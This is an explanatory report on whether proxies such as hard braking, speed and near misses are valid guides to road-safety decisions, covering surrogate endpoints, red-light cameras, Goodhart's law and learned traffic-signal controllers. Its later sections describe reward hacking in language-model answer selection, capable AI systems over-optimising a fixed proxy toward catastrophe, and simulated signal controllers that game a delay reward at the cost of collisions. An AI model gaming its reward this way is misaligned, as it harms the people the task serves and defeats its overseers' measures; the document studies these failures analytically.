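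*Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* (Jackai, Feudjio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies that used near misses to predict short-term crash risk. It found that developers of machine-learning models mainly report measures such as accuracy, AUC, precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of crashes that the model detects). Only a minority tested whether their models still worked when conditions changed.

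Precision and recall are informative together, provided the test data have a realistic share of crashes. For a ranking of roads, a more useful figure is the share of later deaths and serious injuries that occurred on the highest-ranked roads, counting only as many roads as the authority can afford to treat. This share needs to be compared with the share for another ranking. If the top 1% of segments by hard braking later had 8% of the deaths and serious injuries, and the top 1% by traffic had 7%, the braking data would have added little.

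An authority that wants to weigh costs against benefits also needs to check calibration, meaning whether the predicted numbers match what happens. If a model predicts a total of 20 serious crashes across 1,000 segments, chance could explain an actual total of anywhere from about 11 to 29. A total of 60 would show that the model predicts far too few crashes, even if it ranked the segments correctly.

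### Cyclists inside an average

Good overall results can hide failures for particular groups. Suppose a city has 900 crashes involving only cars and 100 involving cyclists, and a model finds 80% of the car-only crashes but 10% of the cyclist crashes. It finds 73% of crashes overall, so its developer might not notice that it misses nine out of ten crashes involving cyclists.

A good overall result can also hide failures on the most severe casualties. Deaths are only about 1% of recorded road casualties in Britain, so a model could miss every death and still find nearly 99% of casualties. Results also need splitting by area, because the relationship between proxy and crashes can differ between places, as it did between Virginia and California. A statewide average could also hide poor results in a district where few drivers use the app.

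These checks are uncertain for small groups. If a model detects five of ten crashes involving cyclists, its true detection rate could be from about 19% to 81%. An authority can narrow that range by combining several years of data or working with neighbouring authorities. It should still publish results for small groups, along with the range, because leaving them out would hide a possible failure.

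The checks also depend on the crash records, which in Britain leave out most cyclists who are hurt falling alone. A model that ignored slippery surfaces could therefore appear to predict cyclist injuries well, because most of the falls it missed would not be in the records. Hospital records would be a better test if the authority could find out where each person fell.

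## If an intervention improves the proxy, does it save lives?

A proxy that identifies dangerous roads may still be a poor guide to making them safer. Engineers put warning signs on bends where people have crashed, so the number of signs on a bend probably predicts crashes there. An authority that took the signs down would improve this proxy but make the bends more dangerous.

Before acting on a proxy, an authority needs to know its intervention-level validity, which is how well an intervention's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on casualties. The evidence has to come from places where somebody intervened and then measured both the proxy and casualties. Comparing roads with one another, as Google did with hard braking, doesn't establish this validity.

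### Prentice's four criteria

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because a trial that waits for deaths can take years. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid proxy, which medicine calls a surrogate endpoint. A test of whether the treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He gave four criteria for checking this. If Z is the treatment, S the proxy, Y the outcome and f a probability distribution, they are:

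1. The treatment changes the proxy: f(S|Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: f(Y|Z) ≠ f(Y).
3. The proxy carries information about the outcome: f(Y|S) ≠ f(Y).
4. For anyone who knows the proxy, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: f(Y|S, Z) = f(Y|S).

The last criterion is by far the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the proxy. It is also hard to confirm, because a small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect, and checking requires the outcome data that the proxy was supposed to replace. A proxy can also meet the criterion for one treatment but not another. For example, average speed might capture nearly all the benefit of a lower speed limit but hardly any of the benefit of a crash barrier.

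### A smoother road

In a hypothetical example, an authority wants to resurface a group of rough rural roads. These roads have 10 hard-braking events per 1,000 miles driven and 20 fatal or serious crashes a year. A second group, with the same length and traffic, has 6 events per 1,000 miles and 15 crashes a year. The authority concludes that cutting hard braking from 10 to 6 would prevent five fatal or serious crashes a year.

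However, the second group has fewer crashes mainly because it has fewer junctions. Potholes cause a lot of hard braking on the rough roads but only two of the 20 crashes. Resurfacing prevents those two, but drivers speed up from 50 to 54 mph because the surface is smoother. With Nilsson's exponent of 3 for fatal and serious crashes, the remaining 18 crashes increase to 18 × 1.08³, or 22.7.

| | Hard braking per 1,000 miles | Average speed | Fatal and serious crashes a year |
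|---|---|---|---|
| Rough roads | 10 | 50 mph | 20 |
| Roads with fewer junctions | 6 | 50 mph | 15 |
| Rough roads after resurfacing, if speeds stayed the same | 6 | 50 mph | 18 |
| Rough roads after resurfacing | 6 | 54 mph | 22.7 |

The authority ignored the junctions, so it expected to prevent five crashes instead of two. It also ignored speed, so it missed that the scheme would do harm.

Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it in terms of average causal effects (ACE). If higher values of the surrogate S and the outcome Y are better, the paradox occurs when the treatment T improves S (ACE(T→S) > 0) and improving S would improve Y (ACE(S→Y) > 0), but the treatment makes Y worse (ACE(T→Y) < 0).

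*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. In this example, the first is that roads with less hard braking have fewer crashes, both with and without resurfacing. The second is that resurfacing shifts the whole distribution of hard braking downwards. The third is that resurfaced roads are no worse than other roads with the same amount of hard braking. Formally, the third condition is P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s), where higher values are better and 1 and 0 mark the treated and untreated cases. The example violates this condition because resurfaced roads have 22.7 crashes, compared with 15 on other roads with the same braking rate.

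A scheme that doesn't meet this condition can still be worthwhile. If speeds had stayed at 50 mph, the resurfaced roads would have had 18 crashes, more than the 15 on the comparison roads but two fewer than before.

Choosing at random which roads to resurface would give a fair estimate of the effect on braking, but junctions would still influence both braking and crashes. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes this problem for randomised trials in general. It also points out that a treatment can harm some people even if it worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate harms nobody. For instance, faster traffic on a smooth road could be most dangerous for people walking beside the road.

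### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial's doctors first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to that drug or a placebo.

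Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

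The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not reveal. The trial proves that such a reversal can happen on a large scale, but we can infer little from one notorious case about how often it does.

### Red-light cameras

Red-light cameras provide some of the best road evidence. The obvious proxy is the number of drivers who run a red light, and cameras clearly reduce it. Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, cite a study of eight junctions where violations fell by 67% in the eight months after installation. But they also cite evidence that most violations happen just after the light changes, before cross traffic has entered the junction. Preventing those violations prevents few collisions, and some drivers who brake suddenly because of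 the cameras are hit from behind.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) examined 132 camera sites in seven American jurisdictions and used the empirical Bayes method to estimate how many crashes the sites would have had without cameras.

| | Expected without cameras | Observed with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 (−24.6%) |
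| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 (+14.9%) |
| Right-angle crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 (−15.7%) |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 (+24.0%) |

The two changes almost cancel out, leaving four fewer crashes out of about 4,000, but an authority that counted only right-angle crashes would have called the cameras a great success.

The researchers therefore weighted crashes by cost. They valued a right-angle crash at $64,468 with an injury and $8,673 without one, and a rear-end crash at $53,659 with an injury and $11,463 without one. The cameras saved about $39,000 per site per year. Leaving out damage-only crashes, which several jurisdictions under-reported, raised the saving to about $50,000.

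Since the two kinds of injury crash have similar unit costs, most of the saving must come from fewer injury crashes. Dividing the study's cost totals by its unit costs suggests that cameras prevented roughly 280 right-angle crashes with some injury and added perhaps two or three dozen rear-end ones. But only 55 of those 280 involved a definite injury. The rest were crashes that police record as a "possible" injury, and the study used one average cost for everything from a possible injury to a death. Counting only definite injuries, the cameras prevented a net 23 crashes in about 370 site-years, or one per site every 16 years.

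Gallagher and Fisher came to a less favourable conclusion in Houston, where voters narrowly banned the cameras in November 2010. The city had cameras at 66 junctions and switched them off straight after the vote. The two economists compared crashes at these junctions with those at similar junctions that had never had a camera. After the switch-off, angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Total crashes fell by 3%, a change well within what chance could produce, and they found no sign that injury crashes rose.

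Put the other way round, cameras meant 21% fewer angle crashes and 22% more crashes of other types. These effects are fairly close to the federal estimates, but the effects on total crashes differed, partly because the junctions had different mixes of crash types. At the federal percentages, a camera leaves total crashes unchanged where there are 61 right-angle crashes for every 100 rear-end ones, which was almost exactly the ratio at the federal sites. In Houston, angle crashes made up 32% of junction crashes before the programme, or 47 for every 100 others. If all the others responded as rear-end crashes did in the federal study, cameras would have raised the total by about 2%.

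The studies also used different methods to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Gallagher and Fisher argue that regression to the mean makes red-light cameras look more effective than they are. San Antonio never had the cameras, yet crashes at its 66 worst junctions of 2003 had fallen by about half by 2010. The federal researchers' empirical Bayes method corrects for this, but the correction is only as good as their model's crash predictions. Studying a sudden removal of cameras avoids the problem but relies on one city.

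Finally, the federal saving covers only the cost of crashes. In *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, a summary for the American Economic Association, Morel (2020) reports that the Houston cameras brought no safety gain even after the economists accounted for the severity of injuries. When they included other effects, such as time spent waiting at lights, they found that the programme was a net loss. Gallagher accepts that cameras could still work at junctions that have many side-on collisions year after year, where the federal researchers also found the largest benefits.

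### Reflector posts in Finland

Reflector posts along the edge of a road help drivers see its course at night, so installing them would improve the road's score on a proxy that measured how well drivers could see the way ahead. In the late 1980s, researchers in Finland formed 20 pairs of rural roads and randomly chose one road in each pair to receive posts.

*Reflector posts* (Kallberg, 1993) reports that after reflector posts were installed on narrow, winding and hilly roads with a limit of 80 km/h, drivers went faster in the dark, by 5 to 10 km/h where the increase was largest. Injury accidents in the dark rose by 40% to 60%. The effects were small on better roads with a limit of 100 km/h.

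The real increase was probably smaller. Three of the roads without posts happened to have exceptionally many accidents before the trial, and a return to normal there would have made the roads with posts look worse by comparison. Randomisation cannot rule out such an imbalance in a trial with only 20 pairs. If those three roads had started with average records, the estimated effects would have been about half as large. Speed alone could explain an increase of that size. Under Nilsson's exponent of 2, going from 80 to 85 km/h adds 13% to injury accidents, and going from 80 to 90 adds 27%.

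By contrast, the Swedish National Road Administration's earlier trial, *Snow Pole Mounted Roadside Reflectors* (1976), found significantly fewer accidents on roads where snow poles had reflectors. But those roads also had fewer accidents in daylight, when reflectors do very little, so the roads may have differed in other ways. The benefit was largest on wide roads and those with limits of 90 km/h or more, which at least fits the Finnish finding that posts were harmful on poor, slower roads.

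### Plotting one effect against the other

Researchers need evidence from many past schemes to judge whether a proxy is generally a good guide to action. They plot each scheme as a point, with its effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on deaths and serious injuries on the other. If the proxy is reliable, the points lie close to a line, whose slope converts a change in the proxy into a change in casualties. The line should also pass near the origin, because if schemes that don't change the proxy still save lives, the proxy is missing something important.

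The studies that Elvik and colleagues reviewed provide this kind of evidence for average speed. This is a good reason to trust a casualty forecast based on a 5% cut in speed more than one based on a 5% cut in hard braking.

Chance can produce a convincing line by itself. Suppose an authority measures hard braking and crashes before and after 20 schemes that do nothing. Both will fall where traffic happens to fall and rise where it happens to rise, so the points will slope upwards. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the general problem as:

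observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the sampling errors

The usual remedy is to estimate the error term and subtract it. Provenzano argues that this can make candidate proxies harder to rank. In his example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and an error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed figures are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the errors leaves the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, but shrinks the gap to 0.2 while the noise in the estimates stays the same. The researcher would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably.

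Provenzano tested the idea on 262 experiments from one consumer platform. In simulations based on them, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Tests on the real experiments ranked the methods similarly, though no single difference was statistically significant. Subtraction would help on a platform where proxies with large shared errors tend to be bad.

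Together, those 262 experiments held only as much information as about ten equally informative ones, and only a tenth of the variance in their measured outcome effects came from real differences in effect. Road data are likely to be as noisy. If each scheme had 20 fatal or serious crashes beforehand, and true effects typically varied by 10 percentage points, chance alone would make the measured effects vary by about 32 points. Real differences would then also account for only about a tenth of the variance.

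### Choosing a proxy from 307 experiments

Technology companies run so many randomised experiments that they can choose proxies from their own records. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a new experiment should track the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

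Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the measured effect within one experiment, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose r is 0.8 for injury crashes and 0.5 for average speed, with deaths as the outcome. In a small trial, noise might be eight times the spread for crashes but a tenth of the spread for speed. Crashes then score 0.8 ÷ √9, or 0.27, and speed scores 0.48. With 16 times as many sites, crashes score 0.65 and speed 0.50, so crashes become the better proxy.

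Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate r and the spread with a statistical model that separates true effects from noise. They combine several proxies, weighting them so that two that move together do not both get a large weight. On 307 experiments from a recommendation system, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy.

If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the chance that a proxy gives the correct sign of the effect is ½ + arcsin(quality) ÷ π. For a quality of 0.30, that is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the mistakes would be in experiments with almost no true effect, where they would do little harm.

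The method assumes that past and future experiments come from the same population, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption. It is plausible for thousands of small changes to one website, but hardly for speed humps, resurfacing and cameras, which affect safety in very different ways.

### A 98% success rate

A more direct test of a proxy is how often it would have led to the right decision. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, reports that the best proxies in two public datasets agreed with the long-term outcome in 98.4% of decisions. But the experiments were simulated. In the advertising data, all 50 experiments were random slices of a single trial in which the treatment worked, and in the video data the treatment worked in 29 of 30 experiments. The best proxies approved every treatment, so a rule of approving everything would have scored just as well.

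Amudala describes a harder test in which Netflix researchers used 14 days of data to predict 63-day outcomes in 200 real experiments. The predictions were consistent with the outcomes 95% of the time, but only 79% of the changes that the researchers would have launched based on them were worth launching.

In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process at Meta, with separate checks on whether a proxy is accurate for individuals, whether it leads to the same decision, and whether it still works in a new setting. Accuracy for individuals is not enough, because a proxy's errors may depend on the treatment. They rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six applications they describe.

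### The surrogate index

An authority with only one randomised trial could use the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019 and published in 2026. It combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The analyst first uses ordinary historical records to estimate the average outcome for each combination of short-term measures S and background characteristics X:

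h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated effect of the treatment is then the average of h among treated sites minus the average among untreated ones. The economists tried this on a job-training trial in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

The method depends on three assumptions. The treatment must be random, or as good as random given X. The short-term measures must capture the whole effect of the treatment, as in Prentice's last criterion. And the relation between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the trial as in the historical records.

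An index based only on hard braking would have predicted 15 crashes on the resurfaced roads in the earlier example. Adding speed and the number of junctions to the index should help, but historical records can also be misleading about speed. Motorways are the fastest roads and among the safest per mile, so a model without enough detail about road design could wrongly predict that raising speeds would prevent crashes.

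### What an authority can do with six schemes

Most road authorities have a few before-and-after studies and no randomised trials, so the methods for choosing proxies from past experiments are of little use to them. If six schemes showed a correlation of 0.8 between effects on a proxy and effects on casualties, the true correlation could be from about zero to 0.98, even if the authority had measured each effect perfectly.

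An authority does better to start with crash evaluations of the same treatment on similar roads elsewhere, then use the local proxy to check that the treatment is working as it did there. If 20 mph zones in other towns cut both speeds and injuries, a similar fall in speed in a new zone is some evidence that injuries will fall there too. If speeds have not changed, the authority has little reason to expect the same benefit.

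The authority can also produce better evidence at little extra cost. Funding for safety schemes is usually spread over several years, so some sites have to wait. If engineers pair similar sites and pick at random which of each pair to treat first, the sites still waiting form a fair comparison group. Engineers could eventually judge the effect on casualties as well as on proxies by combining their results with those of neighbouring authorities.

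Before each scheme, engineers can list the ways it might hurt people without worsening the proxy, such as faster traffic or a shift in crash type, and work out how large a change would cancel the benefit. Suppose resurfacing should prevent 10% of fatal and serious crashes if speeds stay the same. If these crashes rise with the cube of average speed, a 3.6% increase in speed would cancel that benefit. On a 50 mph road this is less than 2 mph, which a roadside detector could pick up within days of the road reopening.

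## What happens when an algorithm optimises the proxy?

A proxy is more likely to mislead when a program picks the best score from thousands of options than when an engineer resurfaces one road. This is because an option can get the best score either by being safe or by having a large error in its favour.

### A rule from monetary policy

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose economists notice that spending rises whenever bank lending does. If the government then caps bank lending to hold down spending, people can borrow from lenders outside the cap, and bank lending becomes a worse guide to spending. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a wider version of Goodhart's law, which covers measures that become targets, in a 1997 article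 on British universities.

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms: selecting on noise (regressional), leaving the range where the proxy worked (extremal), intervening in a way that breaks the proxy's link with the goal (causal), and gaming by other people (adversarial). They note that these often occur together.

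### Choosing on noise

In the regressional case, the proxy is the true value plus random error, so the highest scores tend to contain large errors. Suppose an authority scores junctions by hard braking. It standardises the scores and the true risks, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, then for a junction that scores 3:

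expected true risk = correlation × score = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

A junction chosen for a score 3 standard deviations above the mean is therefore only 1.5 above the mean in true risk, on average. True risks vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. The junction has a 4% chance of being safer than average and a 4% chance of having a true risk at least 3 standard deviations above the mean. Regression to the mean in crash counts is an example of this effect.

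Searching more junctions still helps. On average, the top scorer among 10 junctions has a score of about 1.5 and a true risk of 0.8, while the top scorer among 1,000 has a score of about 3.2 and a true risk of 1.6. The wider search finds a junction with about twice the true risk, but the score also overstates that risk by about twice as much.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric can avoid this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right, because multiplying each score by the correlation gives an unbiased estimate but cannot recover information that the proxy never contained. If every score is equally reliable, this correction doesn't change the ranking.

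The correction does change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. A quiet lane that scores 3, where the correlation is only 0.3, has an expected true risk of 0.9. A main road that scores 2, where the correlation is 0.7, has an expected true risk of 1.4 and should come first. Empirical Bayes estimates correct crash counts in much the same way.

### Long waits, insurance letters and speed cameras

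Extremal failures happen when a program pushes the proxy beyond the range of the data. Suppose junctions where pedestrians wait 20 seconds to cross have 20 conflicts a day between pedestrians and turning cars. Junctions where they wait 40 seconds have 12, because the signals give people fewer chances to walk in front of turning cars. A program that extended this trend in a straight line would predict no conflicts with a 70-second wait. But if people lose patience after 45 seconds and cross on red, a 70-second wait could be the most dangerous setting.

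In that example, people's behaviour changes outside the observed range. The model can also be too simple, even if nobody behaves differently. A program that applied Nilsson's speed exponents for fast rural roads to slow town streets would make this mistake.

Causal failures happen when someone acts on a variable that is correlated with harm but doesn't cause it. Suppose that 5% of vehicles are uninsured and have three crashes a year per 100 vehicles, while insured ones have one. A model that treated insurance as the cause would predict a 9% fall in crashes if every vehicle were insured. But if uninsured drivers crash more because they take more risks, a letter that gets them to buy insurance may not prevent any crashes. The police could also no longer use insurance status to identify the riskier drivers.

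Adversarial failures involve people with their own goals. If an authority judges a 40 mph road by the speeds recorded at a fixed camera, drivers can slow to 38 mph for the camera and return to 46 mph after it. Drivers will appear to obey the limit even though they exceed it on most of the road. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases like this, where a reward or penalty gives people a reason to change the metric's value, from cases where people exploit a metric for purposes the authority never considered.

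### How far to push a proxy

Recent mathematical work tries to establish when stronger optimisation does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the proxy M as the goal G plus an error. They represent stronger optimisation by raising a threshold m and keeping only cases where M exceeds it. If the goal and error are jointly normal, then for high thresholds:

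average G when M > m ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. For the standardised junctions, a and b are 1 and c is −0.5, so the average true risk is about half the threshold, as in the earlier calculation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. Raising the cutoff score still selects junctions that are more dangerous on average, but the score becomes a poor guide to which of the selected junctions is worst. Among junctions that score above 3, the correlation between score and true risk is only about 0.15, compared with 0.5 among all junctions. An authority could trust that its shortlisted junctions were dangerous as a group without trusting their ranking.

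The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter of its previous value.

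An algorithm that ranks roads by hard-braking rate could pick out safe ones, since one startled driver can produce a very high rate on a quiet lane. If such lanes are safe, a program that looks for ever higher rates will find more and more of them. An authority can reduce the problem by ranking a road only after vehicles have driven a minimum total distance on it.

A program can also optimise by generating n options and keeping the one with the best score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this method for choosing among a language model's answers. It proves that as n grows, the true value of the chosen answer rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once, either way. If that held for signal plans, a developer who could measure true safety would have at most one turning point to look for.

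Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of true value, which is too general. Suppose a program generates random signal plans and picks the one with the highest score. Plans between the 40th and 70th percentiles by score are safe, as are the top 1%, and the rest are unsafe. The chance of picking a safe plan is 31% with one plan, 35% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so it changes direction twice, while the theorem allows only one change. The theorem holds if true safety changes direction at most once as the score rises.

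Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are mainly concerned with AI systems far more capable than any signal controller. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system that fully optimises a fixed proxy will do catastrophically worse than one that acts at random. But limited optimisation can do better than the starting point. They limit it by having the system maximise:

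λ × expected proxy score − distance from its usual behaviour

A small λ keeps the system close to what it did before. The proof shows that there is a proxy and a value of λ that improve on the starting point, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them.

The result about catastrophe depends on there being a vast range of possible outcomes. Its simplest version also assumes that we can't learn whether one outcome is good from knowing whether another is. A signal controller chooses among a few phases, and similar timings usually have similar effects, so we can infer little about traffic lights from the result. The argument for staying close to a plan with a known safety record is easier to apply. SCOOT already changes each green phase by only a few seconds at a time.

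### A reward for short queues

Researchers have trained many signal controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program observes the junction, chooses which movements get a green light and receives a number that reflects the result. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) gives vehicle waiting time, queue length and "pressure" (roughly, the imbalance between traffic arriving and leaving) as examples of rewards. A reward based on queues could be:

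r = −(number of vehicles queueing)

The program learns to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier queues count a little more than later ones.

This reward can favour dangerous timings. In the United States, drivers turning left cross oncoming traffic. A "protected" left turn has its own green phase, while a "permitted" one lets drivers turn through gaps in that traffic. Suppose protected turns leave nine vehicles queueing and permitted turns leave six. The rewards are −9 and −6, so the program will choose permitted turns however many near misses they cause. A crash would affect the reward only by holding up traffic.

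A developer could subtract w points from the reward for each conflict. If permitted turns caused one more conflict in each period, their reward would be −6 − w, and the program would switch to protected turns once w exceeded 3. The choice of w therefore determines how much delay the program accepts to avoid a conflict. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* notes that rewards of this kind often need extensive tuning.

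The queue reward also leaves out pedestrians. Twenty pedestrians waiting to cross have no effect on it, while one waiting car lowers it by a point. The reward has no term for speed either, though a driver who meets no queue may go through the junction faster.

### Less delay, more collisions

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that minimises delay alone. They used SUMO, which simulates individual vehicles, and made drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. They then added safety rules based on a federal manual. One rule treats a permitted left turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph.

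The researchers tried several ways of using the rules. One overrode the program's choice whenever it broke a rule, and others penalised unsafe choices during training. They also tested two earlier methods that combine delay and safety in a weighted sum. These are the averages over ten runs at an invented junction:

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, delay only | 10.66 | 24.5 |
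| Learned, penalty in the training error | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Learned, unsafe choices overridden | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Learned, penalty in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Learned, weighted sum of rewards | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Learned, weighted sum of long-term values | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| Fixed timings | 27.38 | 7.0 |

Compared with fixed timings, the delay-only controller cut delay by 61% but had 3.5 times as many collisions. Adding a safety penalty to the reward eliminated collisions in these runs and still cut delay by 39% compared with fixed timings, although delay was 56% higher than with the delay-only controller.

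The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 collisions is only two collisions in ten runs, which chance could easily produce. The delay-only figures are also labelled with a different learning algorithm from the one Du and colleagues say they used for this test, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. However, the delay-only controller also had more collisions than fixed timings in their three other tests, one of which used a different set of possible actions at a simulated copy of a real junction in Cologne.

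Overriding the traffic-light program's unsafe choices didn't prevent every collision, because the rules covered left turns but not the amber light. Some cars entered on amber and were still in the junction when other traffic arrived. A weighted sum of rewards worked well when the lights followed a fixed order, but it didn't minimise collisions when the program could choose any phase next.

Learned control sometimes looks safer than fixed timings. *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024) reports another simulation, in which rear-end conflicts fell from 2,582 under fixed timings to 592 under a learned controller. Total conflicts fell by 71%, but crossing conflicts fell by only 11%, from 253 to 225. A program rewarded for lowering the total could neglect crossing conflicts, even though side-on crashes were about four times as likely as rear-end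 ones to cause a definite injury in the federal study of red-light cameras.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers on their usual reward in one simulated environment, then scored them in another on a hidden objective that they had not been trained on. Four versions of that objective emphasised efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. The safety version included conflicts measured by time to collision, which the controllers could not observe in training.

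Al Rafi and colleagues measured "regret", the gap between a controller's score and that of one trained directly on the hidden objective. Controllers moved straight from one environment to the other had positive regret. The researchers tried three ways to close the gap. One estimated the hidden weights from overall scores and retrained the controller, but kept the original as a fallback, so it never deployed a controller that scored worse than the original. The other two had no fallback and could sometimes do worse than no correction.

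All three studies used simulations, and Al Rafi and colleagues included only vehicles. *SafeLight* simulates unusually aggressive drivers, so its collision counts are useful for comparing controllers but cannot predict crashes on a street. None of the studies shows that a learned controller has reduced injuries on real roads.

### Protecting the driver's side

People also optimise proxies without an algorithm. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a "small overlap" crash test. In the test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only 25% of its front end, to imitate clipping a tree, a pole or an oncoming car. For several years, the institute tested only the driver's side. According to Auto Connected Car's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*, two of the institute's reasons were that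 not every car has a passenger and that a design that works on one side may not work on the other, because cars are partly asymmetrical.

Manufacturers strengthened the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of running the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level. Three others, including the Honda CR-V, earned the second-best rating, according to Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add “Small Overlap” Crash Test for Passenger Side*. The remaining three did worse.

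Some of the differences were visible. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* describes a Toyota RAV4 with an extra connection between the bumper and the main structure on one side only. The two sides of a Subaru Forester looked the same, but the passenger's side crumpled much further inwards. The institute suspected that Subaru had used different or thicker material on the driver's side.

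None of this required cheating, and the driver's-side test worked well for drivers. There is no evidence that it made passengers less safe than before, but they missed out on an improvement because nobody was measuring their side. IIHS reported that more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Only some of those crashes would have resembled the test.

The institute then added a passenger-side rating and, according to Gardner Web's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*, required equal protection on both sides for its top award. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that no vehicle in the first official round had a poor or marginal passenger-side structure. The models differed from those tested in 2016, so comparing the two rounds doesn't measure the new rating's effect exactly. But Becky Mueller, an engineer at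 the institute, said some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention.

The institute had already addressed this problem in another test. Mays explains in *Driver, passenger may not get same crash protection* that the institute chooses at random which side of a car's roof to test for strength, so a manufacturer that reinforced only one side would have a 50% chance of having the other side tested.

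### Braking for a score

Insurers and fleet managers score individual drivers using telematics (driving data from a phone or a device in the car). Many of these scores penalise hard braking, which can give a driver a reason not to brake.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 mph, 40 metres from a stop line, when the light turns amber. If she takes one second to react, she has to brake at about 3.4 m/s² to stop in time, and an app with a threshold of 3 m/s² would record a hard-braking event. If she keeps going, she reaches the line three seconds later, just as a British light would turn red, and her braking score is unaffected. At 25 mph, she could stop by braking at about 2.2 m/s², without a penalty. The score therefore rewards both approaching more slowly and taking the risk of driving on through amber.

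Some drivers reportedly run lights or avoid braking to protect their scores. These accounts are plausible, but anecdotes cannot show how common such behaviour is or whether it causes crashes. Researchers have better evidence that feedback changes the behaviours the apps measure.

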